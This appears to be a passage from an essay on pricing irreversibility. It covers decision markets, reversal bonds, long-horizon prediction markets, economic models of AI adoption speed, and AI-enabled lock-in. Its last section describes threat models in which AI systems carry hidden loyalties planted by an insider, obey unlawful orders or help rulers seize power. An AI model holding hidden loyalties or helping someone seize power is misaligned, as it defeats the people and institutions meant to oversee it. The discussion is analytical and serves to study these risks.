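Markets on the cost of reversing a policy would probably give poor forecasts, because their bets stand only if the government adopts the policy and later reverses it. If the chance of adoption is 50% and the chance of a later reversal is 10%, there is a 95% chance that the bets will be cancelled, so traders will have little reason to correct the prices. A binding quote from a company that would have to carry out the reversal would be more useful.

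The closest thing in use is a flat margin. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation governed by decision markets, has used a 3% gap between average prices as its threshold, according to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. A flat margin can screen out noise, but it is the same for reversible and irreversible changes.

Hanson has suggested two levels of rules, with changes to the deeper level less frequent and harder to approve. He intended the deeper level to hold limits on what later proposals may do, such as limits on transferring ownership, but an organisation could also put its least reversible decisions there. He would also let markets that operate under a cautious rule approve a less cautious one. Traders could judge in the same way whether a proposed schedule of charges would raise welfare, so officials would not have to invent the figures.

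### A bond to pay for reversal

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed that companies post a bond before starting activities that might damage the environment. As *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) explains, the regulator would consult independent scientists and set the bond at the cost of the worst damage the activity could do. If the company showed after an agreed period that the damage was smaller, it would get back the difference and part of the interest. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and possibly compensation.

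The bond extends the idea of a deposit on a glass bottle. It also moves the burden of proof to the company, which has to show that it did little harm. Cornwell and Costanza list three uses of bonds in the United States at the time: plugging underground injection wells, restoring public land after oil and gas leases, and logging companies' use of roads on public land.

In a decision market, the proposer of a policy would post a bond large enough to pay for reversing it. This would discourage proposals from people who would benefit from a policy but expect others to clean up afterwards. It would also give proposers a reason to do research before they act. In *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, Perrings considers activities that have no precedent, where only experiments carried out in advance can reveal the effects. If such research rules out the worst case, the regulator can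 reduce the bond.

However, a bond does not measure the value of waiting. Suppose a proposer must post $60 million that would earn 7% elsewhere but earns 3% in the bond. This costs the proposer $2.4 million a year, whether the worst case has a 50% chance or a 1% chance, and whether or not anybody will learn more by waiting.

The bond also shifts the cost of reversal to the proposer without reducing it. If removing a dam costs 60 and the wild valley proves to be worth 30 more than the dam, the dam should stay, but a later government that can spend the proposer's bond on removal may take it down anyway. If a policy drives a species extinct, the bond can pay compensation but cannot restore the species.

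Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, identify three obstacles to such bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. All three would be serious for public policy. An authority that keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to find damage. A citizens' group with a good plan for a new electoral system could not post a bond large enough to cover the cost of undoing it. If the government posts the bond, taxpayers bear the loss.

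Cornwell and Costanza tested the idea with a computer game in which players ran a company for 60 simulated years. They chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid uncertain amounts for damage after it happened, but at a random point between years 20 and 40 the game switched to a bond. In the preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But the bond always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

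Boyd reviewed American rules that make companies prove they can pay for future damage. He describes abandoned environmental obligations as common and concludes that the rules significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, although they could work better. His findings support using bonds for wells and mines, where repair costs are fairly predictable, but they provide little evidence about policies whose worst case nobody can estimate.

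### Money tied up for decades

A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does, and expect to gain 10 cents, or 20%. That is an excellent return if the contract settles tomorrow, but over five years a safe bond that pays 4% a year would earn slightly more. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes how this drives traders away from distant events and distorts the prices of contracts on them.

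The distortion pushes prices towards 50%. The buyer of a 20-cent bet risks 20 cents, while the seller risks 80. A two-cent error therefore offers the buyer a 10% return and the seller only 2.5%, so buyers are more willing to tie up their money. Maresca reports that Page and Clemen found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points when more than 100 days remained, in a study of 1,787 markets.

In a decision market, this bias would push the prices of all the branches closer together. If every branch settled on the same date, their order would usually stay the same, but a real difference might become too small to exceed a fixed margin. If the branches settled on different dates, the bias could also change their order.

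One remedy is to pay interest on open bets. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, began doing this in October 2024 and September 2025 respectively. Few long bets have settled since then, so Maresca simulated 400 markets with AI models as traders. Extending the wait from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of error on average, and paying interest removed about 83% of that added error. Traders put 17% of their wealth into the two-year market when it paid no interest and 62% when it did.

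These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to real decision markets. Every simulated trader received good evidence about the true probability, while traders in a market on a dam would have to pay for their own research. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they rarely took part in pilot runs. And two years is short compared with the decades that a bet on national welfare might last.

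Hanson's plan to hold stakes in bonds or index funds goes further than paying interest, because the winner also receives the investment return. Private bettors have also invested their stakes. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the $640,000 at stake in Warren Buffett's ten-year bet on the stock market went first into a US Treasury bond and then into shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway.

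Good returns do not make the distant future easier to predict. The blogger Paul Hewitt argued that speculators could not forecast national welfare twenty years ahead well enough to choose policies. Hanson replied in *Hewitt on Futarchy* that accuracy falls with distance but never reaches zero. He added that there is no absolute standard of accuracy, so markets need only do better than today's institutions, whose members have weak incentives to look far ahead. *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* makes the same point, that anyone who judges policies by their long-term results has to estimate those results somehow.

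Hanson's reply refutes the claim that poor long-range forecasts rule out futarchy, but it doesn't show that markets would do better, and he concedes that the existing comparisons cover fairly short periods. Pricing the value of waiting is harder than making an ordinary long-range forecast, because traders have to predict what people will learn and how the government will respond, as well as the final result.

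These problems affect the four designs differently. Bets on three branches must last long enough to count the benefits of research, so a shortage of patient traders hurts them most. The option settles in a year, but its payout depends on prices in those same long-lived markets. Bets on the cost of reversal may stay open for decades without a reversal ever happening. A bond ties up the proposer's money rather than the traders'.

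Hanson argues that a market with influence over important policies cannot stay thinly traded, because people who try to move its price attract others who profit by trading against them. This should hold for the "adopt now" and "decide again" branches. The argument is less convincing for the "never" branch, which will rarely win, and for markets that only help officials choose a class. The organisers would have to subsidise those markets.

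### Disputes and evasion

Large bets create pressure on whoever decides what happened. In March 2026, Polymarket users had bet on whether an Iranian missile would hit Israel on a particular day, not counting intercepted missiles. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that bettors pressed a journalist to change his account of the attack, and that one who had staked $900,000 threatened his life. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how prediction markets settle, cites press reports of earlier disputes on Polymarket. One was over Volodymyr Zelensky's clothing, and in another Polymarket accused a large token holder of hijacking the result.

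Those questions were easier to answer than whether a policy is irreversible. With three branches, nobody has to answer that question, but the organisers still need to know when a government has adopted a policy. It might survey a dam site, build a road to it and divert the river before anyone admits that it has made the decision. The option has the same difficulty. A charge requires officials to decide whether clearing a forest that regrows in forty years counts as reversible, and a bond requires somebody to certify that the forest has recovered.

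Hanson would have each proposal name, as a contract can, the rules for interpreting it and the person who will apply them. This settles who decides, but it lets a proposer choose a friendly judge. Traders would allow for that in the adoption price, so it may do little harm in the three-branch market. They can't correct a charge set outside the market in this way, so an independent body should assign the proposal's class.

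Proposers could also divide a policy into parts that look harmless. If charges depend on the class of each proposal, someone who wants to build a dam might first propose only a removable road. Bonds have a similar weakness. Two companies might each clear half of a forest and post a bond for that half, when a rare beetle would survive the loss of either half but not of both. In both cases, officials have to assess the parts together.

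Splitting a project into steps is less rewarding when the bets count all later welfare. If the road makes the dam more likely, the road's adoption price already reflects this. Small steps also produce small price gaps, which may not be clear enough for the steps to pass. Hanson advises grouping minor decisions into a general policy for this reason.

The reward for successful proposals can also encourage people to split up their plans. In one of Hanson's examples, proposers pay a $100,000 fee and get back ten times that amount if the policy passes. Someone who divided a plan into ten parts and got them all approved would make $9 million instead of $0.9 million. Hanson's later scheme weakens this incentive by having proposers bid for a limited number of slots and receive perhaps a third of the value the market expects their proposal to add. Ten parts would then earn about as much as the whole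 plan, but the proposer would have to buy ten slots.

### Trials so far

In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson says that organisations have begun to try decision markets only in the last few years. MetaDAO is the best known, and he has also mentioned a foreign government health body that does not want to be named. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs (online organisations that manage shared funds through blockchain software), according to *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* by Galaxy, a cryptocurrency investment company with an interest in the field.

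Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a trial that ended in June 2025. Optimism, a blockchain network, let a play-money market choose five projects for grants while its usual council chose another five. The goal was to increase the value of assets deposited across a group of related networks. A reader noted in a comment that the market had predicted growth of about $239 million, but actual growth was about $31 million.

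An error this large need not change how the projects rank if the market overestimated them all to the same degree. It would matter much more for a charge set in dollars, because if every predicted benefit is nearly eight times too high, a charge that should block a marginal project will let it through. Comparing the price of adopting now with the price of deciding again is safer if traders are equally optimistic about both.

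## Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

The value of delaying AI adoption depends on how much people would learn in the meantime. Economists began to model this in 2023. Under some assumptions, parts of the economy should do without AI for half a century, while under others a government should adopt it at once, even if it expects a loss at first. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how people find out whether AI is harmful.

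### A disaster that may never come

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster. After a disaster, each sector using the new technology suffers damage every year in proportion to the technology's output. Some sectors can escape the damage by returning to the old technology at once, but others can never switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if they prove to harm students' learning.

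Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will ever happen. Learning is passive, so each year without one makes a disaster seem less likely, however many sectors use the technology.

Let a sector's annual output be O with the old technology and N with the new one, and let the damage after a disaster be d times N. For sectors equally suited to both technologies, the planner should adopt when

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(r − g_N)].

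- μ is the current belief that a disaster will come at all, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. Multiplied together, they give the chance of a disaster this year.
- η is the chance that a sector using the new technology gets stuck.
- The bracket is what a stuck sector loses. It gives up the old technology's output forever, and suffers damage in excess of the new technology's output forever. The outputs grow at g_O and g_N, and r is the discount rate. An income growing at rate g is worth 1/(r − g) times its current annual amount.

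The left-hand side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. The right-hand side is an irreversibility premium per year of use. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and so would the premium, however likely the disaster. Like the Arrow–Fisher rule, the condition compares acting now with acting a little later, so there is no simple option value to add.

In the numerical example, the two technologies start out equally productive. The chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it, and the damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology's output grows by 2% a year.

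Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), has the same parameters and results, except that it reverses an inequality in the result about when adoption speeds up. It also adds an analysis of sectors where the damage would be small.

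The formula also shows when adoption begins. With slower growth, the safest sectors adopt after about 18 years and the most dangerous after 43. With faster growth, the safest adopt after only 9 years, because the new technology pulls ahead sooner, but the most dangerous adopt only after 59. By then, the new technology would produce almost three times as much as the old one.

The planner grows more confident over this period because the disaster has not happened. Its probability falls from 20% to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. If the risk instead stayed at 1% a year, sectors with damage above 3.8 times output would never adopt AI in the slower-growth case.

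### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

Surprisingly, a faster-growing technology takes longer to adopt in full. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology does more harm to a sector that cannot stop using it. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years matters less.

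The table gives the first-year premium as a percentage of a sector's annual output. The last two columns change one of the paper's assumptions so that a stuck sector can return to the old technology after 20 years.

| Annual damage, as a multiple of output | Stuck forever, 2.6% growth | Stuck forever, 3.8% growth | Stuck for 20 years, 2.6% growth | Stuck for 20 years, 3.8% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
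| 1 | 25% | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 96% | 525% | 26% | 28% |
| 5 | 168% | 1,025% | 43% | 47% |

A sector in the middle row has only a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in the first year, but the loss would be so large that the premium is nearly a full year's output. With faster growth, the premium is more than five times as large. Nearly all of that difference comes from damage more than 20 years after the disaster. If stuck sectors could escape after 20 years, full adoption would take about 25 years with slower growth and 15 with faster growth. The paradox would disappear, and faster progress would be a reason to adopt sooner.

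The result is so sensitive because the 3.8% growth rate is close to the 4% discount rate. An income growing at 3.8% is worth 500 times its current annual amount, and most of that value comes from the remote future. Acemoglu and Lensman used a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey in which AI and other automation could add as much as 3.6 percentage points to annual growth. That would raise growth to 5.6%, which is above the discount rate, so future output would have infinite value and the model would no longer work.

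The other inputs are also rough. The 20% comes from doubling the median answer about existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. Acemoglu and Lensman say the parameters are very uncertain. They also assume a planner who is indifferent to risk and measures damage in lost output. They contrast this with a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In Jones's model, the decision to use AI depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether the welfare they can get from consumption has a ceiling. Nobody in the model learns about the risk over time, so quasi-option value plays no part.

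The published version shows that faster growth has the opposite effect in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output. In those sectors, the technology would eventually be worth using even after a disaster, so faster growth shortens the period in which a disaster would make adoption regrettable. Adoption in these sectors should still be gradual. Even a small chance that the damage would be large justifies a longer delay.

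### When harm shows up only in use

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a case in which AI's harms can be discovered only through use. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods, but with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

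If people can stop using AI after the first period, full adoption is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which people get only if AI has proved harmless. If it has proved harmful, they stop using it and the second period is worth zero.

Suppose b = 1, d = 3, β = 0.9 and μ = 40%. Full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, for a total of 0.34. A government that looked only at the expected result of each period would reject AI in both and get nothing. A government that adopts AI accepts the expected loss of 0.2 in order to learn whether AI is safe.

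A small trial would not be enough in this model. If less than a quarter of the economy adopts AI and no harm appears, the chance of harm is still above one third, which is too high to justify continuing. The trial would have cost something without affecting the decision.

Setting the value of full adoption to zero gives the highest chance of harm at which adoption is worthwhile:

μ = (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

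For these figures the cutoff is 49%. Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the cutoff to 90%. That cannot be right, because full adoption would already lose 0.44 at a 60% chance of harm. This error does not affect the general argument that learning by doing favours faster adoption, which Gans repeats in the published version (2025).

The answer changes if nobody can ever reduce the use of AI. Full adoption then brings an expected loss of 0.2 in each period, for a total loss of 0.38. Adopting AI in part of the economy limits the damage and still provides some information, but even the best such plan, covering 36% of the economy, loses about 0.09. The government should therefore not adopt AI at all. Under the draft's formula, it would adopt AI in about 31% of the economy, which also loses about 0.09.

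Permanently adopting AI in part of the economy can still be worthwhile as an experiment when the odds are slightly better. If the chance of harm is 35%, full adoption still loses about 0.1, but adopting AI in 46% of the economy gains 0.09. If no harm appears there, the government can extend AI to the rest with more confidence. If harm does appear, the damage is permanent but less than half of what full adoption would have caused.

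### What decides between the two

In the alternative, which Gans calls "lab learning", tests reveal harm without anyone adopting AI. The next table keeps b at 1, d at 3 and β at 0.9, and shows the highest chance of harm at which the government should still adopt some AI in the first period. Without learning, this cutoff would be 33% throughout.

| | Use can be withdrawn | Use is permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
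| Harm shows up only in use | 49% | 37% |
| Tests are certain to reveal harm | 33% | 21% |

When tests reveal harm and use is permanent, learning lowers the cutoff for adoption from 33% to 21%, which is the familiar argument for an irreversibility premium. When harm shows up only in use and people can withdraw AI, learning raises the cutoff to 49%, which favors adoption. When tests reveal harm and people can withdraw AI, the prospect of learning does not change what the government should do now.

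When harm shows up only in use and use is permanent, learning can either raise or lower adoption. If the chance of harm is between 33% and 37%, a government that would otherwise have rejected AI should try some. A more optimistic government should adopt less than it otherwise would, unless the chance of harm is below 21%, where full adoption is still right.

Real tests fall between the two rows. In the example with a 40% chance of harm and reversible use, waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.54, compared with 0.34 for full adoption now. If the test misses some harmful systems, it must catch at least 72% of them for waiting to be better. Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman estimate the share a real test would catch, which probably varies a great deal between harms.

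Gans expects lab learning to work when a product behaves the same way inside and outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond to AI. Chatbots may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but they may also give students personal tutoring, and a short trial cannot show which effect will matter more once schools have adapted. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a brief test but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

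Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for dangerous abilities that researchers can test for before release, such as finding flaws in software, but much less plausible for AI's effects on employment or politics. A single policy for "AI adoption" would therefore treat very different harms alike.

Gans's reversible case also assumes that the damage stops when people stop using AI, which being able to switch it off doesn't guarantee. If a harmful system did the same damage in the second period after people had stopped using it, full adoption in the example would be worth −0.74 instead of 0.34. Some political and cultural effects might last after use ends.

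Withdrawal also requires an alternative to return to. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that the US Navy's choice of light-water reactors for submarines led private companies to develop the same design for power stations. Heavy-water reactors probably had better safety prospects but fell behind. Keeping an alternative in working order can therefore be valuable even if nobody expects to need it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's slower-growth example, halving the chance that a sector gets stuck would shorten the time to full adoption from 43 years to about 34.

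In the same paper, Gans challenges the idea that a government worried about one technology should move researchers to another. Suppose each advance in the leading technology adds 1 to its annual benefits, and the technology may cause annual harm of 1.5. If it proves harmful after one advance, people should abandon it, but after two advances it would still bring a net gain of 0.5. More research on the leading technology may therefore protect society better than spreading researchers across several.

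This argument holds only if the harm stays the same as the technology improves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, damage grows in proportion to output, so improving a technology that does more harm than good increases the net harm. That assumption seems more realistic for automated fraud or cyberattacks, because a more capable system is also more useful to criminals.

Reducing the damage directly can replace some of the learning. Gans suggests preparing for harm with better cybersecurity, social insurance and tools against misinformation. If such measures cut the damage in his model from 3 to 2, full adoption at a 40% chance of harm would gain 0.2 in the first period, so it would be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything from it.

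### Trying AI on a few users first

A developer may learn much more from the first users of a system than from later ones. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study beta testing, in which a developer releases a system to a limited group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. They assume that each additional user adds less than the one before to the chance of a clear answer.

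Suppose that chance equals the share of users raised to a power α, which is below 1. When full release would bring a loss at first, the best share of users to include is

(αΛ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to the whole population. Here Λ is the expected later gain from a clear answer, divided by the expected loss now from full release.

If the chance of harm in Gans's example is 50%, full release loses 0.5 in the first period and gains 0.45 later, so it is not worthwhile. With α at ½ and Λ at 0.9, the best test covers 20% of users. The test loses 0.1 at first and has a 45% chance of producing an answer worth 0.45, which adds about 0.2 on average. Its net value is about 0.1, which is better than either full release or doing nothing and is the testing value discussed earlier.

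Guerreiro and colleagues assume that if a release is irreversible, the second period does not matter, so testing has no value. They leave out permanent release to a small group, which can still provide evidence on whether to include everyone else, as in Gans's second case.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) asks when a single company should install AI. Deploying a system earns the company money immediately, but the system may capture only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly but teaches the company how to use AI. Running a pilot or waiting lets the company see how good AI has become before it commits. The table gives some of Tewari's illustrative values.

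| Expected improvement in AI | Share a deployed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 140% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 140% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

If AI is expected to improve by 80%, deploying now is best when the system will capture at least 48% of the improvement. If the expected improvement is 140%, the threshold rises to 73%. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but here it is because today's system will soon be obsolete. A modular system, in which the company can easily replace the underlying AI model, reduces that risk.

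Tewari's model counts only the company's own returns, so it can't show whether society should delay. The pilot builds skills by a known amount and doesn't reveal whether AI is safe. Tewari discloses that he works for a firm that invests in AI, and he chose the numbers to illustrate the model. He includes a simple cost of delay. If waiting or running a pilot loses customers to competitors, the company subtracts that loss from the value of those options, which makes it deploy sooner.

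Some evidence suggests that companies do wait. In a 2026 study cited by Tewari, Gandhi and colleagues found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. They attribute this to uncertainty and the option to wait, although these firms may also have expected less demand for their existing products.

### Getting developers to wait

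A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with companies that bear the square root of the full damage, so that companies in a sector facing damage of four times output would count only twice output. Under their formula, full adoption would then take about 31 years instead of 43 with slower growth, and about 40 years instead of 59 with faster growth. Companies may also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from spreading AI-made disinformation even if this were disastrous for democracy.

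A tax on using the technology can correct this if its rate differs between sectors. The tax should equal the part of the irreversibility premium that the company ignores. In the first year of the slower-growth example, this is 45% of output for a sector with damage of three times output. A single rate for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. If regulators cannot set separate rates, they can let the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and bar the others from adopting until a fixed date.

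In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans prefers to make companies pay for harm after it happens. He finds that this often works better than restrictions set in advance, because companies then consider new evidence about harm instead of following a rule made before that evidence arrived.

Guerreiro and colleagues object that liability fails if developers are more optimistic than the public. In Gans's example, suppose a developer would have to pay for damage of 3 and thinks the chance of harm is 20%, while the regulator thinks it is 40%. If the developer collects the whole benefit of 1, it expects to gain 0.4 in the first period, while the regulator expects society to lose 0.2. To set a tax that corrected for the developer's optimism, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and the developer would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower the tax.

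Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a beta test. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether the system can go on general sale. Financial regulators already run similar schemes, known as regulatory sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Koh and Sanguanmoo, who conclude that the limit on the number of users should change as the regulator learns.

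Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs, and by that measure two-stage approval gives the best outcome. If the developer's optimism is justified, the regulator may hold back a useful system needlessly. The case for this policy therefore depends on the regulator judging the risk better than the developer, or at least on the test being informative enough to make their beliefs converge.

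### A pause as a way to learn

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The laboratories never agreed, so nobody found out what they would have learned from a pause, but the economic models help to show what it could have achieved.

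A six-month pause would have achieved very little if its only purpose had been to see whether bad news arrived. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, six months without a disaster lowers the probability of ever having one from 20% to 19.6%. A better reason, given in the letter, was that laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. This might have reduced the harm itself or improved the tests. In Gans's reversible example, waiting is right if it produces tests that catch 80% of harmful systems, but not if they catch only 70%.

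The letter also asked for a pause in training, whereas Gans's model is about adoption. People could have kept using and learning from existing systems while laboratories held back more powerful ones. Such a pause combines waiting with learning by doing, though it reveals little about dangers that appear only in more powerful systems.

The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". Rivals can cause the harm that a pause is meant to avoid. In Gans's example with perfect tests, waiting is worth 0.2 more than adopting, which equals the expected loss it avoids in the first period. If one developer pauses and half of its users switch to an equally risky competitor, the public avoids only half of that loss. The developer also gives up revenue, and it may not pause at all for fear of being overtaken. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lian and Schaab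 on the same problem between countries.

Developers sometimes restrict a release on their own. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a company would do this to learn about risks to society. Guerreiro and colleagues now cite Project Glasswing, the AI developer Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026. They describe its purpose as gathering information about possible risks before wider deployment.

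In their own model, a developer tests on more users than a regulator would choose, so one voluntary restriction does not show that developers wait long enough. Releasing an AI model only to trusted users can reveal what it can do, but not how criminals would use it. A restricted release may also give other people time to strengthen their defences, which is a good reason to delay even if nobody learns anything new about the AI model. However, that benefit is a reduction in expected damage and not part of quasi-option value.

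## Irreversible shifts in power, institutions and culture

In most economic models of AI adoption, people who discover that AI is harmful can still respond. But AI could also change who is able to respond. A ruler with AI systems that obey him may have no reason to act on evidence of harm, and a public whose values have changed may no longer see the effects as harmful.

Lock-in is a state in which power, rules or values persist for a very long time because the means of changing them are gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive. They must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic way to get it back. A country that lets AI make most of its decisions may meet the first condition, but not the second if voters can put people back in charge next year.

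The case for an irreversibility premium depends on what would make a shift permanent, what people would learn by waiting, who could still act on that knowledge, and whose values are used to judge the result.

| Shift | What would make it permanent | What waiting could teach | Who could still act afterwards | Whose values judge the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Rulers no longer need anyone who could refuse an order | Whether the AI systems have hidden loyalties or obey unlawful orders | The ruler, and perhaps foreign states | The ruler's |
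| AI keeps rules in force | Exact copies of the enforcing system, and no rival strong enough to stop it | How well the rules suit new conditions, with no date when learning ends | Whoever the rules allow to amend them | The founders' |
| People gradually lose influence | Institutions stop needing people, and people lose the skills to take over again | Which tasks AI does well, but little about the combined effect | Fewer people after each step | Disputed, since people may be rich but have little say |
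| AI and its users reinforce each other's beliefs | New evidence no longer changes anyone's mind | Whether AI narrows opinion, as long as some people do not use it | Everyone in theory, but few may want to | Those of people whom the shift has already influenced |

### What a free choice later is worth

Suppose a reform has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 a year forever and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 3 a year forever. The interest rate is 5%, each year's result comes at the end of the year, and the status quo is worth zero. After one year, people will know whether the reform is harmful, even if they have not adopted it. A benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

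| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt the reform permanently | (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3) ÷ 0.05 | 12 |
| Wait a year, then adopt it unless it is harmful | 0.9 × 20 ÷ 1.05 | 17.1 |
| Try it for a year, then end it if it is harmful | 0.6 ÷ 1.05 + 0.9 × 20 ÷ 1.05 | 17.7 |

Waiting is worth 17.1 only if someone is free to choose next year and uses what people have learned. If the country never gets the reform without such a choice, waiting beats permanent adoption only when the chance of that choice exceeds 12 ÷ 17.1, or about 0.70.

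That threshold depends on what happens when the free choice is lost. It falls to 0.10 if later officials would ignore the news and adopt the reform permanently, and rises to 0.86 if a hostile group would impose an arrangement worth −20.

The trial is worth 17.7 only if people can end a harmful reform after a year. If they can't, the trial becomes permanent adoption. If people are certain to have a free choice after waiting, the trial is better than waiting only if the chance of being able to end a harmful reform is above 90%. But if a free choice is equally likely after waiting and after a trial, the trial is always better, because people who lose the choice are left with a reform that is good on average instead of with nothing. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether trying the reform would make the later choice less free.

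### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, and any of them may refuse an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup requires. A head of state could build an AI workforce loyal to him personally. An insider could build hidden loyalties into systems that everyone else believes are neutral, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to seize control.

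The same machines could then keep the ruler in power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe automated police that suppress uprisings and surveillance systems that find dissenters by searching more data than any human force could read. They also think a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a stable global tyranny would destroy most of the future's expected value even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. Similarly, in the reform illustration, a harmful reform that lasts forever causes a loss of 60, and one with a 1% chance of ending each year still causes a loss of 50.

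This shift resembles the dam more closely than the others do. Before a government gives AI control of weapons or police, auditors can look for hidden loyalties and test whether the systems refuse unlawful orders. They can do this without arming the systems, so much of the useful information is available without adoption. After a seizure of power, the same findings would help only the ruler.

However, the premium applies to the part of the policy that removes the later choice, and a government may be able to change that part and keep the rest. It could automate supply depots first, or require several independent offices to approve any use of force. If such safeguards make it almost certain that the government can reverse a mistake, a limited trial is better than delay.

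### Rules that AI keeps in force

A constitution can survive for centuries because people copy its text exactly, but each generation of judges reads it differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI could remove this drift. Computers can store a detailed statement of goals without loss, and AI systems could keep interpreting and enforcing it in the same way. They concluded that an institution relying on AI in this way could last for millions of years or longer if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simple method: a regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

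This argument shows what might be possible without establishing how likely it is. It assumes that developers can build AI systems that reliably pursue a stated goal, and that nobody outside the institution is strong enough to stop it. An exact copy also preserves the original's faults, some of which may appear only in conditions the designers never tested.

Many people would welcome some permanent rules, such as a treaty in which two countries limit their automated armies and build the limits into the machines so that neither side can cheat. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such a treaty could last even if both sides came to regret it. If the treaty had the same costs and benefits as the reform, a clause letting the countries end it by mutual consent after a year would raise its value from 12 to 17.7. Neither country could leave alone, so each would keep its protection against the other.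 An exit clause would defeat the purpose of some other commitments, such as a threat to retaliate, which works only if the enemy believes nobody will call it off.

An amendment procedure is more useful than waiting for complete information when rules are meant to last for centuries, because it lets a government adopt the rules now and change them as people learn more. Waiting makes little sense for such rules, since people will never finish learning about new conditions or about ethics.

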